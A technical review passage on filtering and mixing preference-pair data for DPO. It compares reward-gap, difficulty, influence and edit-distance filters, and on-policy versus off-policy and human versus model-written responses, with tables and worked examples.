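A poor rejected response can also indicate a poor prompt. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, argue that unclear prompts lead to bad and widely varying responses. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), drops a prompt if the rejected response is short or scores low, or if the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is large. They took 20,000 prompts from real chatbot users, sampled 64 responses to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and used a reward model to pair the best with the worst. They kept a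 pair only if its rejected response was above the median in score and length and its reward gap was below the median.

DPO on the 4,538 pairs left after filtering gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.8 per cent, compared with 48.4 for all 20,000. For Llama 3.3 70B, a similar filter raised the win rate from 54.3 to 67.7. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated responses from ten models, RIP raised it from 25.2 to 34.6 using half the pairs. Asking a 405-billion-parameter model to judge the 20,000 prompts directly gave no improvement.

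GPT-4 rated 31.6 per cent of the original prompts as low quality. Filtering on the rejected response's score alone reduced this to 7.9 per cent, filtering on its length to 14.5 per cent, and filtering on the gap to only 26.5 per cent. RIP also removed every prompt that GPT-4 had declined to answer for safety reasons, 12.3 per cent of the original set. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it would be a serious fault for a harmlessness dataset. Refusals are short and often score low, so the filter would delete the prompts that the dataset is meant to cover.

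The length rule could also create a source cue. If people write shorter answers than the model, the filter removes many pairs in which the human answer was rejected and keeps those in which it was chosen. Human style then predicts the label better than before filtering.

### The reward gap

A label is more likely to be right when the two responses' scores are far apart. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) show that random label errors shrink a model's estimate of how much the responses differ, and that training on the pairs with the largest gaps raises the estimate again. They measure an external gap with a reward model, and an implicit gap with the implicit rewards of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs.

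The two gaps were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, so Deng and colleagues combine them. They rescale each gap to a number between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability that the label is right. If these probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined probability is

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A pair with 0.7 on both measures gets 0.84, while a pair with 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.69. A pair on which both measures moderately agree therefore scores higher than one with a very large gap on only one measure. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways.

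| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit gap | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Largest combined probability | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Most negative implicit gap | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

Only the combined rule did well on all three datasets. The external gap appears to do worse than random selection on HH, but the two-point difference could be chance with 400 test prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the best 10 per cent of UltraFeedback gave Llama 3 8B a length-controlled win rate of 19.5, against 17.3 for the full dataset. For the Instruct version, the figures were 30.0 and 28.6.

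The gain is by far the largest on TL;DR, the only one of these datasets with much human writing. But nearly half of TL;DR's comparisons pair a human-written summary with a model's, so the filter may have changed the mix of sources as well as the gaps, and the win rates can't be used to separate the two effects.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) measured such a shift in an experiment with Direct Nash Optimization, which trains on preference pairs much as DPO does and includes some responses from a stronger teacher model. Raising the minimum gap from one to five points cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The share of pairs in which the teacher wrote the chosen response rose from about 30 per cent at the two lowest settings to between 35 and 38 per cent at the others. The win rate stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 per cent and was highest at a gap of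 three. The experiment had no unfiltered run, so it can't show whether filtering helped.

### Difficulty for the current model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too hard for a model to learn from, even when the labels are right. They measure a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss under a model that was not trained on it. To do this, they split the dataset in half, train a copy of the model on each half, and use each copy to calculate the loss on the other half. They do this for three different splits and average each pair's three losses. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the pairs with the lowest average loss, starting with the easiest.

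Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.1 for Mistral 7B and 24.9 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.1 and 18.2 for ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO scores from an earlier paper, so different training settings may explain part of the gain. But in their own runs with four models, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 per cent. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of a smaller dataset did not prevent the drop, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main cause.

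Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. On the smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to train on rose from 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81 per cent for one with 14 billion.

On a mixed dataset, a pair can be difficult just because the better answer comes from the source that usually loses. Suppose model-written answers usually win, and the copies have learnt to give model style an extra 1.0 of implicit reward. In two new pairs, quality alone puts the better answer ahead by 0.5. In the first, a model wrote the better answer and a person wrote the worse one, so the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. In the second, the authorship is reversed, so the margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. Selective DPO would tend to keep the first pair and drop the second, although both labels are correct and the quality gap is the same. The remaining data would then favour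 model style even more.

### Influence on other pairs

Zhang and colleagues measure how much training on a pair would help with a separate validation set. The influence of a pair $d$ is approximately the inner product of two gradients:

$$I(d) \approx \big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}},\; \nabla_\theta \ell(d) \big\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average DPO loss on the validation set and $\ell(d)$ is the loss on the pair $d$. If their gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers one loss also lowers the other.

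Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each. Only the middle group steadily lowered the loss on a test set. The loss rose with the low-influence pairs. With the high-influence pairs, it fell at first but later rose again while the average margin kept growing, a sign that the models were enlarging the margins of a few pairs at the expense of many others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the validation labels are themselves imperfect, so models trained on pairs that match them too closely may learn the labels' flaws.

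Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues use two substitutes that together take five minutes. The first is the current model's loss on a pair minus the loss of a copy trained on the validation set, and the second is the pair's implicit reward margin. Their filter, which outperformed reward-model filtering on AlpacaEval, keeps pairs in the middle range of both. Training on only the discarded pairs gave win rates of 61.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 58.3 for Qwen3 8B, lower than training on the full dataset.

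The filter selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap between models of the same family. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. Gao and colleagues tested this more directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that a 3-billion-parameter model had ranked by difficulty. The larger model improved less than it did with its own ranking. So a developer can't assume that a dataset filtered for one model will suit another.

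For mixed data, the choice of validation set matters most. Zhang and colleagues used 20 per cent of the training data as theirs. If authorship predicts the label in the full dataset, it will also do so in such a sample, and pairs that teach the model to rely on authorship will appear useful. A validation set in which human and model responses win equally often would reduce this risk.

### Large gaps or moderate ones

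These rules conflict over which pairs to keep. Selective DPO keeps the pairs with the lowest DPO loss. Because the loss falls as the implicit reward margin grows, these are the pairs with the largest margin, so Selective DPO belongs with the rules that keep pairs with a large gap.

| Rule | Who or what measures the gap | Pairs kept | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined probability | A reward model and a small DPO-trained model | Largest gaps | Existing datasets and on-policy samples |
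| Selective DPO | Copies of the model being trained | Largest gaps | UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset |
| Middle-range filter | The model being trained | Moderate gaps | UltraFeedback |
| RIP | A reward model or human raters | Smaller gaps | Best and worst of 64 samples, and HelpSteer2 |

The first three all exclude pairs with a strongly negative implicit gap, where a DPO-trained model prefers the rejected response. Deng and colleagues' results support this, since such pairs gave the worst or nearly the worst results on every dataset. The damage does not show in the training loss, which fell as fast on these pairs as on the best ones.

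The disagreement about the largest gaps may come partly from how researchers made the pairs. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 assigned the labels, so a small gap according to another model may mean that a label is wrong. In the pairs that Yu and colleagues built from 64 samples, the same reward model assigned the labels and measured the gaps, so a small gap was little evidence of a label error. A large gap meant that the model that generated the samples had answered the prompt well at least once and very badly at least once.

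Deng and colleagues also tested a low-gap rule, which keeps pairs whose two responses depend on the prompt to a similar degree. When Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on its own samples, its win rate was 35.0 with this rule, 36.4 with their combined rule and 32.3 with the full dataset. When the base version of Llama 3 8B was trained on the same samples, its win rate was 11.1 with the low-gap rule and 21.7 with the combined rule. Low-gap pairs seem more useful when the model being trained wrote the responses, though this is only one comparison.

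Beta matters too, because a smaller value lets the model learn from large-gap pairs for longer. With a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.1, Deng and colleagues matched the full dataset's results using 3,000 selected pairs, a twentieth of the data.

Work from 2026 has not settled the question:

- *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes models for reading text in images, accepts a pair if the better response scores at least 900 and leads by at least 200. It also adopts Selective DPO's removal of very difficult pairs.
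- *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination, discards both extremes. It subtracts the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model from the chosen one's and keeps the central 95 per cent of pairs.
- *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the rule during training. It first compares the best reasoning strategy for a problem with all the others, then turns mainly to pairs with the same strategy and a gap below 0.15.
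- *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) makes the case for small gaps in its title, on condition that developers train on them in the right way.

Starting with large differences and moving on to small ones is a plausible compromise. On mixed data, the central-95-per-cent rule would probably discard a larger share of cross-source pairs than of other pairs, because human text is often much less probable under the reference model than the model's own text.

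### Desired and incidental differences

Two responses can differ greatly in quality and still make a poor pair if they differ even more in tone, layout and length. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score that compares the two kinds of difference. The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) is

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that would turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The top of the fraction stands for the differences a developer wants the model to learn, and the bottom for all differences.

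Suppose an annotator improves a model's answer with 60 token edits, which change its log-probability by 20 and raise its reward by 0.04. The original and edited answers form a pair with a DCRM of about 0.00012. Another annotator writes a new answer whose reward is 0.08 higher than the model's, but the two answers are 450 edits apart and their log-probabilities differ by 220. This pair has a DCRM of about 0.00003. The edited pair scores about four times as high even though its reward gap is half as large.

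Huang and Goyal trained Llama 3.2 1B on five sets of responses to the UltraFeedback prompts. The DCRM values in the table use the paper's enlarged scale.

| Training pairs | Edit distance | DCRM | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 14.2% |
| Both from the model being trained | 434 | 7.53 | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma 2 9B | 370 | 3.15 | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral 7B | 526 | 1.68 | 19.4% |
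| Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 542 | 1.17 | 20.0% |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 0.44 | 10.3% |

The last two rows give unusually clear evidence about source cues, because the responses are identical and only the labels differ. The reward model chose Gemma's response in about 70 per cent of pairs. Always choosing Gemma reversed the labels on the other 30 per cent and left the model worse than before training. The model picked up Gemma's habits, such as using more emojis. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, however, it scored 14.9, compared with 13.6 for the model trained on the reward model's choices.

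Across all of Huang and Goyal's trained models, the correlation between a dataset's DCRM and the improvement in win rate was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation. No single component of DCRM correlated as strongly. They then used DCRM to choose new pairs from existing responses. For pairs of Gemma and Mistral responses, the win rate rose from 20.0 to 24.5, though part of this gain may come from having several responses per model to choose from instead of one. With the Llama model's own samples, where both methods chose from the same pool, it rose from 22.8 to 24.8. A similar test on Llama 2 7B produced almost no gain. Without the reward gap in the formula, Llama 2's win rate fell from 22.4 to 14.8, so small distances alone don't help.

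In a mixed dataset, filtering by DCRM would favour same-source and lightly edited pairs over pairs of independently written human and model answers. This would weaken source cues, but it would remove most of the human writing if most of it is in cross-source pairs. Choosing similar pairs might also increase likelihood displacement, although edit distance alone did not predict it in Razin and colleagues' tests.

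### One threshold or one per source

A developer can also filter by source, fixing the share of pairs that each source supplies. When Li and Khashabi varied the proportions of on-policy and off-policy data, an even split worked best. The developer still needs a score to choose which pairs to keep within each source, and reward model scores aren't comparable across all kinds of text. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that 17 reward models all gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed. A single score threshold would therefore remove too many pairs with long prompts.

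The same could happen to human writing. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, people wrote 250 of the chosen responses and a model wrote 750. Readers would rate the two groups equally good. The reward model's scores for the model-written responses are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but it scores every human-written response one point lower than it otherwise would because the style is unfamiliar.

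| Filter | Human-written kept | Model-written kept | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| One threshold at 0 | 40 | 375 | 10% |
| Each source's own median | 125 | 375 | 25% |

The single threshold removes 84 per cent of the human-written responses and half of the model-generated ones. Separate thresholds for the two groups keep 85 better-than-average human-written responses that the single threshold removes only because of their style.

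But suppose the reward model is right and the human responses are one point worse. The scores, the thresholds and the 85 rescued responses would be the same, but all 85 would be below the standard that the model-written responses had to meet. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone, and needs people to rate a sample from each source without knowing who wrote what. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, 100 ratings from each source would estimate the difference in average quality to within about 0.3 points, which is enough to detect a one-point difference.

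A biased scorer does more harm in a gap filter. A dataset might have 100 pairs in which a human answer beat a model's and 100 in which it lost, always by a true gap of 1. If the scorer takes one point off for human style, the measured gap is 0 in the first group and 2 in the second. A minimum gap of 0.5 then removes every pair that the human answer won and keeps every pair that it lost. Authorship now predicts the label perfectly, although it did not predict it before filtering. To avoid this, the developer would have to rank the gaps separately for pairs that the human answer won, pairs that the model's answer won and same-source pairs.

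Setting a separate threshold for each source corrects the reward model's bias only if that bias is the same for all responses from that source. If the reward model penalises distinctive human writing more than other human writing, the human responses that pass the filter will be the ones that read most like a model's.

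## Effects on helpfulness and general ability

Developers usually mix sources to make a model more helpful. Most experiments measure helpfulness with a chat benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2, and some add tests of mathematics or knowledge. The experiments usually divide the data into on-policy responses, which the model being trained generated, and off-policy responses, which came from elsewhere. Almost all the off-policy responses come from other models rather than people, so the results show what a model gains from text unlike its own but are only indirect evidence about human writing.

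### An even mixture of on-policy and off-policy data

Earlier studies often compared PPO, which trains on the model's own samples, with DPO on a fixed dataset, so both the algorithm and the data differed. Li and Khashabi used DPO throughout and changed only the responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B on off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, on pairs written by the starting model, or on equal parts of both. Every run used the same number of pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

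| Training data or method | Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Off-policy | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| On-policy | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| Equal mixture | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

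The simple mixture beat HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, two more complicated methods from earlier work, in every column of the results table. HyPO trains on off-policy pairs and uses on-policy samples to penalise drift from the reference model. DPO-Mix-P samples its pairs from blends of the current policy and the starting model.

Li and Khashabi report an average improvement of 6.03 points over single-source training, but this figure covers only Tulu 3. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives 3.00 points. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense and following precise instructions. Its lead over the better single source on these was 0.35 to 1.12 points, so most of the benefit appeared in chat.

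These win rates are comparable only within the study. Before DPO, the Tulu 3 model scores 8.52 here and 12.7 in Pan and colleagues' experiments, which generated the test answers differently.

### Different benefits for different tasks

On-policy and off-policy data gave similar overall scores, but Li and Khashabi found that each helped with different tasks. They used a small OpenAI model to sort the AlpacaEval prompts into 16 categories and examined four of them. For Llama 3.1, on-policy training beat off-policy training by 5.72 points on mathematics and 7.02 on coding, while off-policy training did better by 2.85 points on creative writing and 3.29 on personal recommendations.

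This pattern is plausible because a model's own attempts at a mathematics problem contain the mistakes it actually makes, while other models can supply ideas for a story that it would rarely produce itself. But AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, or about 50 per category on average. With 50 prompts, a win rate of 28 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty about their difference, but a gap of three points could still easily be chance. The judge also chooses the answer it prefers, without checking the mathematics against an answer key.

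Li and Khashabi found that the advantage of on-policy training did not grow with the length of the answers, so they ruled out the simple explanation that it helps with whatever needs a long answer.

They also tested whether the mixture works simply because it contains more varied responses. Sampling from Llama 3.1 at higher temperatures, which makes its word choices more random, did not help. The win rate was 26.94 at a temperature of 1 and 26.18 at a temperature of 3. Asking the model for a different answer each time lowered it to 21.41, below the score before DPO. These varied responses were of lower quality, with average reward scores between −9.44 and −10.77, compared with −3.39 for the mixture. More variety therefore didn't help when it came with lower quality, but the test can't show what variety would add at equal quality.

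### Small amounts of on-policy data

Pan and colleagues replaced only 10 or 20 per cent of their UltraFeedback pairs with pairs containing on-policy text. They did this for two datasets, one with good chosen responses and one with poorer ones, as scored by the Skywork reward model.

| Average score of chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
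| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

On-policy data raised the win rate by almost five points when the chosen responses were good, but by less than two when they were poorer. The mathematics score rose by up to 1.4 points. Because answers on that test are marked right or wrong, the gain gives some independent support to Li and Khashabi's finding about mathematics. The gains were not general, however, since the truthfulness score fell by about two points.

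The true benefit of on-policy data when the chosen responses are poor may be even smaller. In Pan and colleagues' main results, a dataset whose chosen responses average −4.90 scored 25.8. The dataset with an average of −4.18 scored 26.7, and compared with that score, the on-policy data added only 0.7 to 1.0 points. The two datasets also had rejected responses of different quality, so the chosen responses may not explain the whole difference.

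Pan and colleagues describe their on-policy pairs in two conflicting ways. They sampled eight responses from the starting model, kept the one with the highest reward and compared it with the existing chosen response. In their algorithm, the higher-scoring of the two becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one. This should replace many poor chosen responses with better ones, so the small gain on the poorer dataset would be surprising. However, the main text describes the new responses only as rejected ones, and an appendix states that the chosen responses stayed the same. If the appendix is right, the poor chosen responses remained and a small gain would be expected.

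The best proportion of on-policy data remains uncertain. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20 per cent because they expected a larger share to make training unstable, while Li and Khashabi found an even split best with the same starting model. The two studies built their pairs differently. Pan and colleagues paired an on-policy response with an off-policy one, whereas Li and Khashabi combined a set of on-policy pairs with a set of off-policy pairs.

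### Which source wins

Two mixtures with equal amounts of text from each source can have opposite effects, depending on which responses are marked as preferred. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same Tulu 3 model. For each prompt, they took four responses from Tulu 3 and four from a pool of other open models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored each response from 0 to 9.

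They compared four ways of choosing pairs, with the same distribution of score gaps in each:

- Pure-Off used only off-policy responses.
- Low-Mix drew pairs from one on-policy and four off-policy responses, so about a fifth of the text was on-policy.
- Mid-Mix paired one on-policy response with each of the four off-policy ones.
- Pure-On used only on-policy responses.

Mid-Mix scored highest, 1.38 points above Pure-Off and 2.56 above Pure-On. Better off-policy text is unlikely to be the reason, since Tulu 3's responses averaged 6.69 on the judge's scale, above the simple average of 6.45 for the other 16 models.

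Every Mid-Mix pair contains one human-written and one model-generated response, and either can be the preferred one. In a further test, He and colleagues kept the even split but made the preferred response come from the same source in every pair. The table also includes the starting model's scores, which they report separately.

| Training pairs | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
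| None (before DPO) | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 | 16.87 |
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| On-policy always chosen | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| On-policy always rejected | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

When the on-policy response was always the rejected one in each pair, the model ended up slightly worse than before training. When it was always the preferred one, the model's scores rose on ArenaHard and WildBench, where GPT-4 models judge chat answers, but fell on LiveBench, which checks answers against known solutions.

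He et al. suggest that the model learnt to use style as a shortcut. All the on-policy text comes from one model, so its style is easy to recognise, and in this dataset it predicted every label. This explanation is consistent with the DPO objective, which rewards whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones.

Wider score gaps may also have contributed. These pairs set high-scoring responses from one source against low-scoring ones from the other, and He and colleagues don't report matching the gaps to those in Mid-Mix. In a separate test, training on pairs with gaps of four or more gave an ArenaHard score 11.8 points lower than training on pairs with gaps of two or three. An effect of that size could account for the 7.1-point drop when the on-policy response was always preferred, but not for all of the 18.8-point drop when it was always rejected.

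He and colleagues attribute the larger drop to DPO suppressing the model's own outputs when they always appear as rejected responses. This can't be the full explanation, because Pan and colleagues' online DPO also rejected the model's own text every time, and the model still improved. But Pan and colleagues kept generating new rejected responses, while He and colleagues used a fixed set, so their policy could keep moving away from its old style long after it had stopped writing that way. This would explain why the results differ, though neither study tested it.

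### How much mixing adds

He and colleagues added their recommendations to one training recipe step by step, using 14,000 preference pairs. Training on ordinary DPO data raised the average score over five benchmarks from 34.03 to 40.37.

| Change | Average afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response on its own instead of in pairs | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Use pairs with moderate score gaps | 42.60 | 0.45 |
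| Require high scores for the chosen responses | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Mix on-policy and off-policy responses | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Select prompts on which models' scores vary little | 45.68 | 1.07 |

Mixing sources added less than better labels, better chosen responses or better prompts. The size of each gain may depend on the order of the steps, since later changes had less room to improve the result. But chosen responses also mattered in a separate test, where training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave an average score 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, with the same distribution of gaps. This fits Pan and colleagues' results and fDPO's gain in helpfulness from removing pairs with weak chosen responses.

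The result on prompts resembles Yu and colleagues' finding that prompts with very uneven responses make poor training material. The filter used by He and colleagues kept prompts only if the scores of responses from five models had a variance of at most 1.5. On average, this worked 2.2 points better than asking two large models which prompts were good.

### Models that need other models' text first

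The best source also depends on the model being trained. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, using either UltraFeedback responses or the model's own responses in each round. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
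|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | – | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained 9.45 points from its own responses and 3.14 from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained 5.58 from its own responses and 12.65 from UltraFeedback. After a round of UltraFeedback, however, Zephyr gained far more from its own responses. Phi-2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback in each round, and a first round on its own responses made it worse.

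Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has not yet learned what good answers look like, so it needs varied examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good answers and needs high-quality pairs to improve them. On this account, Llama 3 was in the second stage before the experiment began, Zephyr reached it after a round of UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never reached it.

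### Testing the two-stage account

Zephyr's own responses are on-policy, but they also differ from UltraFeedback's in variety and quality. To separate the effects of these properties, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama 3. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in a pair come from one model, as in on-policy data. The Llama 3 responses were also better than UltraFeedback's, with GPT-4 Turbo preferring a random Llama 3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen one in 58.84 per cent of cases, after correction for length.

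| Who wrote the pairs | Zephyr trained from its SFT version | Zephyr trained after a round of UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | 20.77 | 23.77 |
| Llama 3 | 13.53 | 29.32 |
| Zephyr | 13.70 | 33.28 |

Like Zephyr's own text, Llama 3's helped much less than UltraFeedback at first and much more afterwards. So on-policy sampling can't be the main reason for the reversal. Neither can quality alone, because Llama 3's text was better than UltraFeedback's but helped less in the first round.

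It is less clear that variety is the reason. Sun and colleagues measure a dataset's variety by subtracting the rejected response's log-probability from the chosen one's and averaging over all pairs. Differences of +40 and −40 average to zero, so a varied dataset can score the same as one whose paired responses are nearly identical. The measure also depends on length, because longer responses have lower log-probabilities. UltraFeedback may instead have offered a clearer contrast between good and bad answers. Its pairs come from models of very different ability, while two responses from Llama 3 are often about equally good, which also makes them harder for a small preference model to label correctly.

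Repetition may explain part of the change in the second round. Sun and colleagues seem to have used the same UltraFeedback pairs in both rounds, whereas the responses from Llama 3 and Zephyr were new to the model. Training on the same pairs again would probably add little at any stage. Repetition can't explain why training on its own text worked better for Llama 3 from the start, but it weakens the evidence that Zephyr moved from one stage to the other.

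Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing training data. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two responses from the current model with each of two off-policy responses. The model should train on whichever type of response wins more often overall. If the off-policy responses do, the model is in the injection stage. The test used 2,000 prompts and took about 3 per cent as much computation as an epoch of training.

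The paper defines the resulting score as the share of comparisons that off-policy responses win, but the paper's interpretation only makes sense if the score is the share that the model's own responses win. On that reading, Llama 3 starts at 0.62, Zephyr at 0.40 and Phi-2 at 0.23. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's score rises to 0.66, which correctly predicts that Zephyr should switch to training on its own responses.

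The test predicted the better source in eight of nine cases for these three models, and in all six for two others, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B. These 14 correct predictions out of 15 are weaker evidence than they appear, because in eight of the nine cases for Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, the two sources gave win rates less than two points apart. AlpacaEval's margin of error is roughly 1.5 points at win rates around 5 per cent, so many of these differences could individually be due to chance, although they all favour off-policy data, as predicted.

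The test failed only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own text. Zephyr's score of 0.58 meant the test favoured more on-policy data, but UltraFeedback added 8.52 points and Zephyr's own responses only 5.46. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with UltraFeedback's. PairRM had rated Zephyr's responses higher than the judge in those comparisons did, so the test's reliability depends on the preference model it uses.

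The test amounts to training on whichever source currently writes better answers, which is a sensible but limited rule of thumb. In the Llama 3 control, Llama 3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's but were the worse choice for training Zephyr in the first round. A developer also needs to know whether the pairs contain a useful contrast.

Li and Khashabi's results don't fit the two stages well either. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on-policy and off-policy UltraFeedback data scored within 0.6 points of each other, while Sun and colleagues found a gap of more than six points for the similar Llama 3. The studies used different preference models, and Sun and colleagues set beta to 0.01 instead of 0.1, which lets the model change more. Li and Khashabi also took all their on-policy responses from the starting model, so they never compared their even mixture with a second round of fresh samples,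 which gave Llama 3 its best result. Sun and colleagues switched completely between sources and left gradual blending to future work.

### Which judge assigns the labels

The labels can also change the result when the responses stay the same. He and colleagues compared labels from the Skywork reward model with labels from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that scored their other data. Skywork scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard test of agreement with known preferences, while the Llama model scored 84.0. Yet DPO on the Llama model's labels gave better results on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

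Pan and colleagues found the reverse. They compared Skywork with another language model acting as judge on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts where their judgements differed. DPO worked better on the data Skywork selected. Together, the studies show that a judge's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its labels will be for training. They don't show that one type of judge is generally better, because they used different prompts and judges.

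The prompt given to the judge had an even larger effect. When the Llama model scored one response at a time, DPO averaged 43.45. Presenting two responses at once lowered the average to 41.47, and adding a detailed checklist and a request for explanations lowered it to 40.33. Averaging five scores for each response was also worse than using a single score.

All of these labels came from models. Developers who have both human and AI labels for the same responses can combine them, and the result depends on how they do it. Suppose people prefer a detailed answer to a concise one 60 per cent of the time, while an AI judge biased towards length picks it 90 per cent of the time. With a beta of 1, DPO on the human labels multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by 1.5, and DPO on the AI labels multiplies them by 9. If half the labels come from each, the detailed answer wins 75 per cent of the pairs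 and its odds triple, so the mixture reduces the effect of the AI judge's bias but doesn't remove it.

Sending each preference pair to whichever judge is more reliable for it, AI or human, can produce more accurate labels than using either alone. Suppose an AI judge labels 90 per cent of easy pairs and 55 per cent of hard ones correctly, while people label 75 per cent of both correctly. If half the pairs are easy, the AI judge is right 72.5 per cent of the time and people 75 per cent. Giving the easy pairs to the AI judge and the hard ones to people results in 82.5 per cent correct labels. However, the developer has to know in advance which pairs are hard for the AI judge, because splitting them evenly at random gives only 73.75 per cent.

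### Evidence on human-written responses

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) has a more direct comparison. It reports DPO results for the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on datasets in three groups:

- The human-annotated group includes Anthropic's HH, HelpSteer and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models.
- The web-scraped group consists of StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and SHP-2, a successor to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset.
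- The synthetic group includes UltraFeedback and Orca pairs.

Synthetic data generally gave the best results, especially for truthfulness. In the best dataset, an AI had judged several aspects of each response separately, such as honesty and helpfulness. Preference training affected truthfulness and instruction-following most. It did not improve factual knowledge, where all the models scored within a point of each other.

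This is evidence against using forum data as it stands, but it doesn't show that people write worse training examples than models. Only the web-scraped group has human-written responses. HH, for example, has human labels but model-written responses. AlpacaFarm appears in two groups, once with human labels and once with GPT-4's. The forum datasets also differ from UltraFeedback in their prompts and take their labels from votes, and Reddit replies have a different purpose from an assistant's answers.

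Li and Khashabi report that HelpSteer2 contains responses from several models and from human annotators, and that an even mixture of this data with on-policy text beat either source alone. They did not report separate results for the human-written responses, so the gain may have come entirely from the other models' text.

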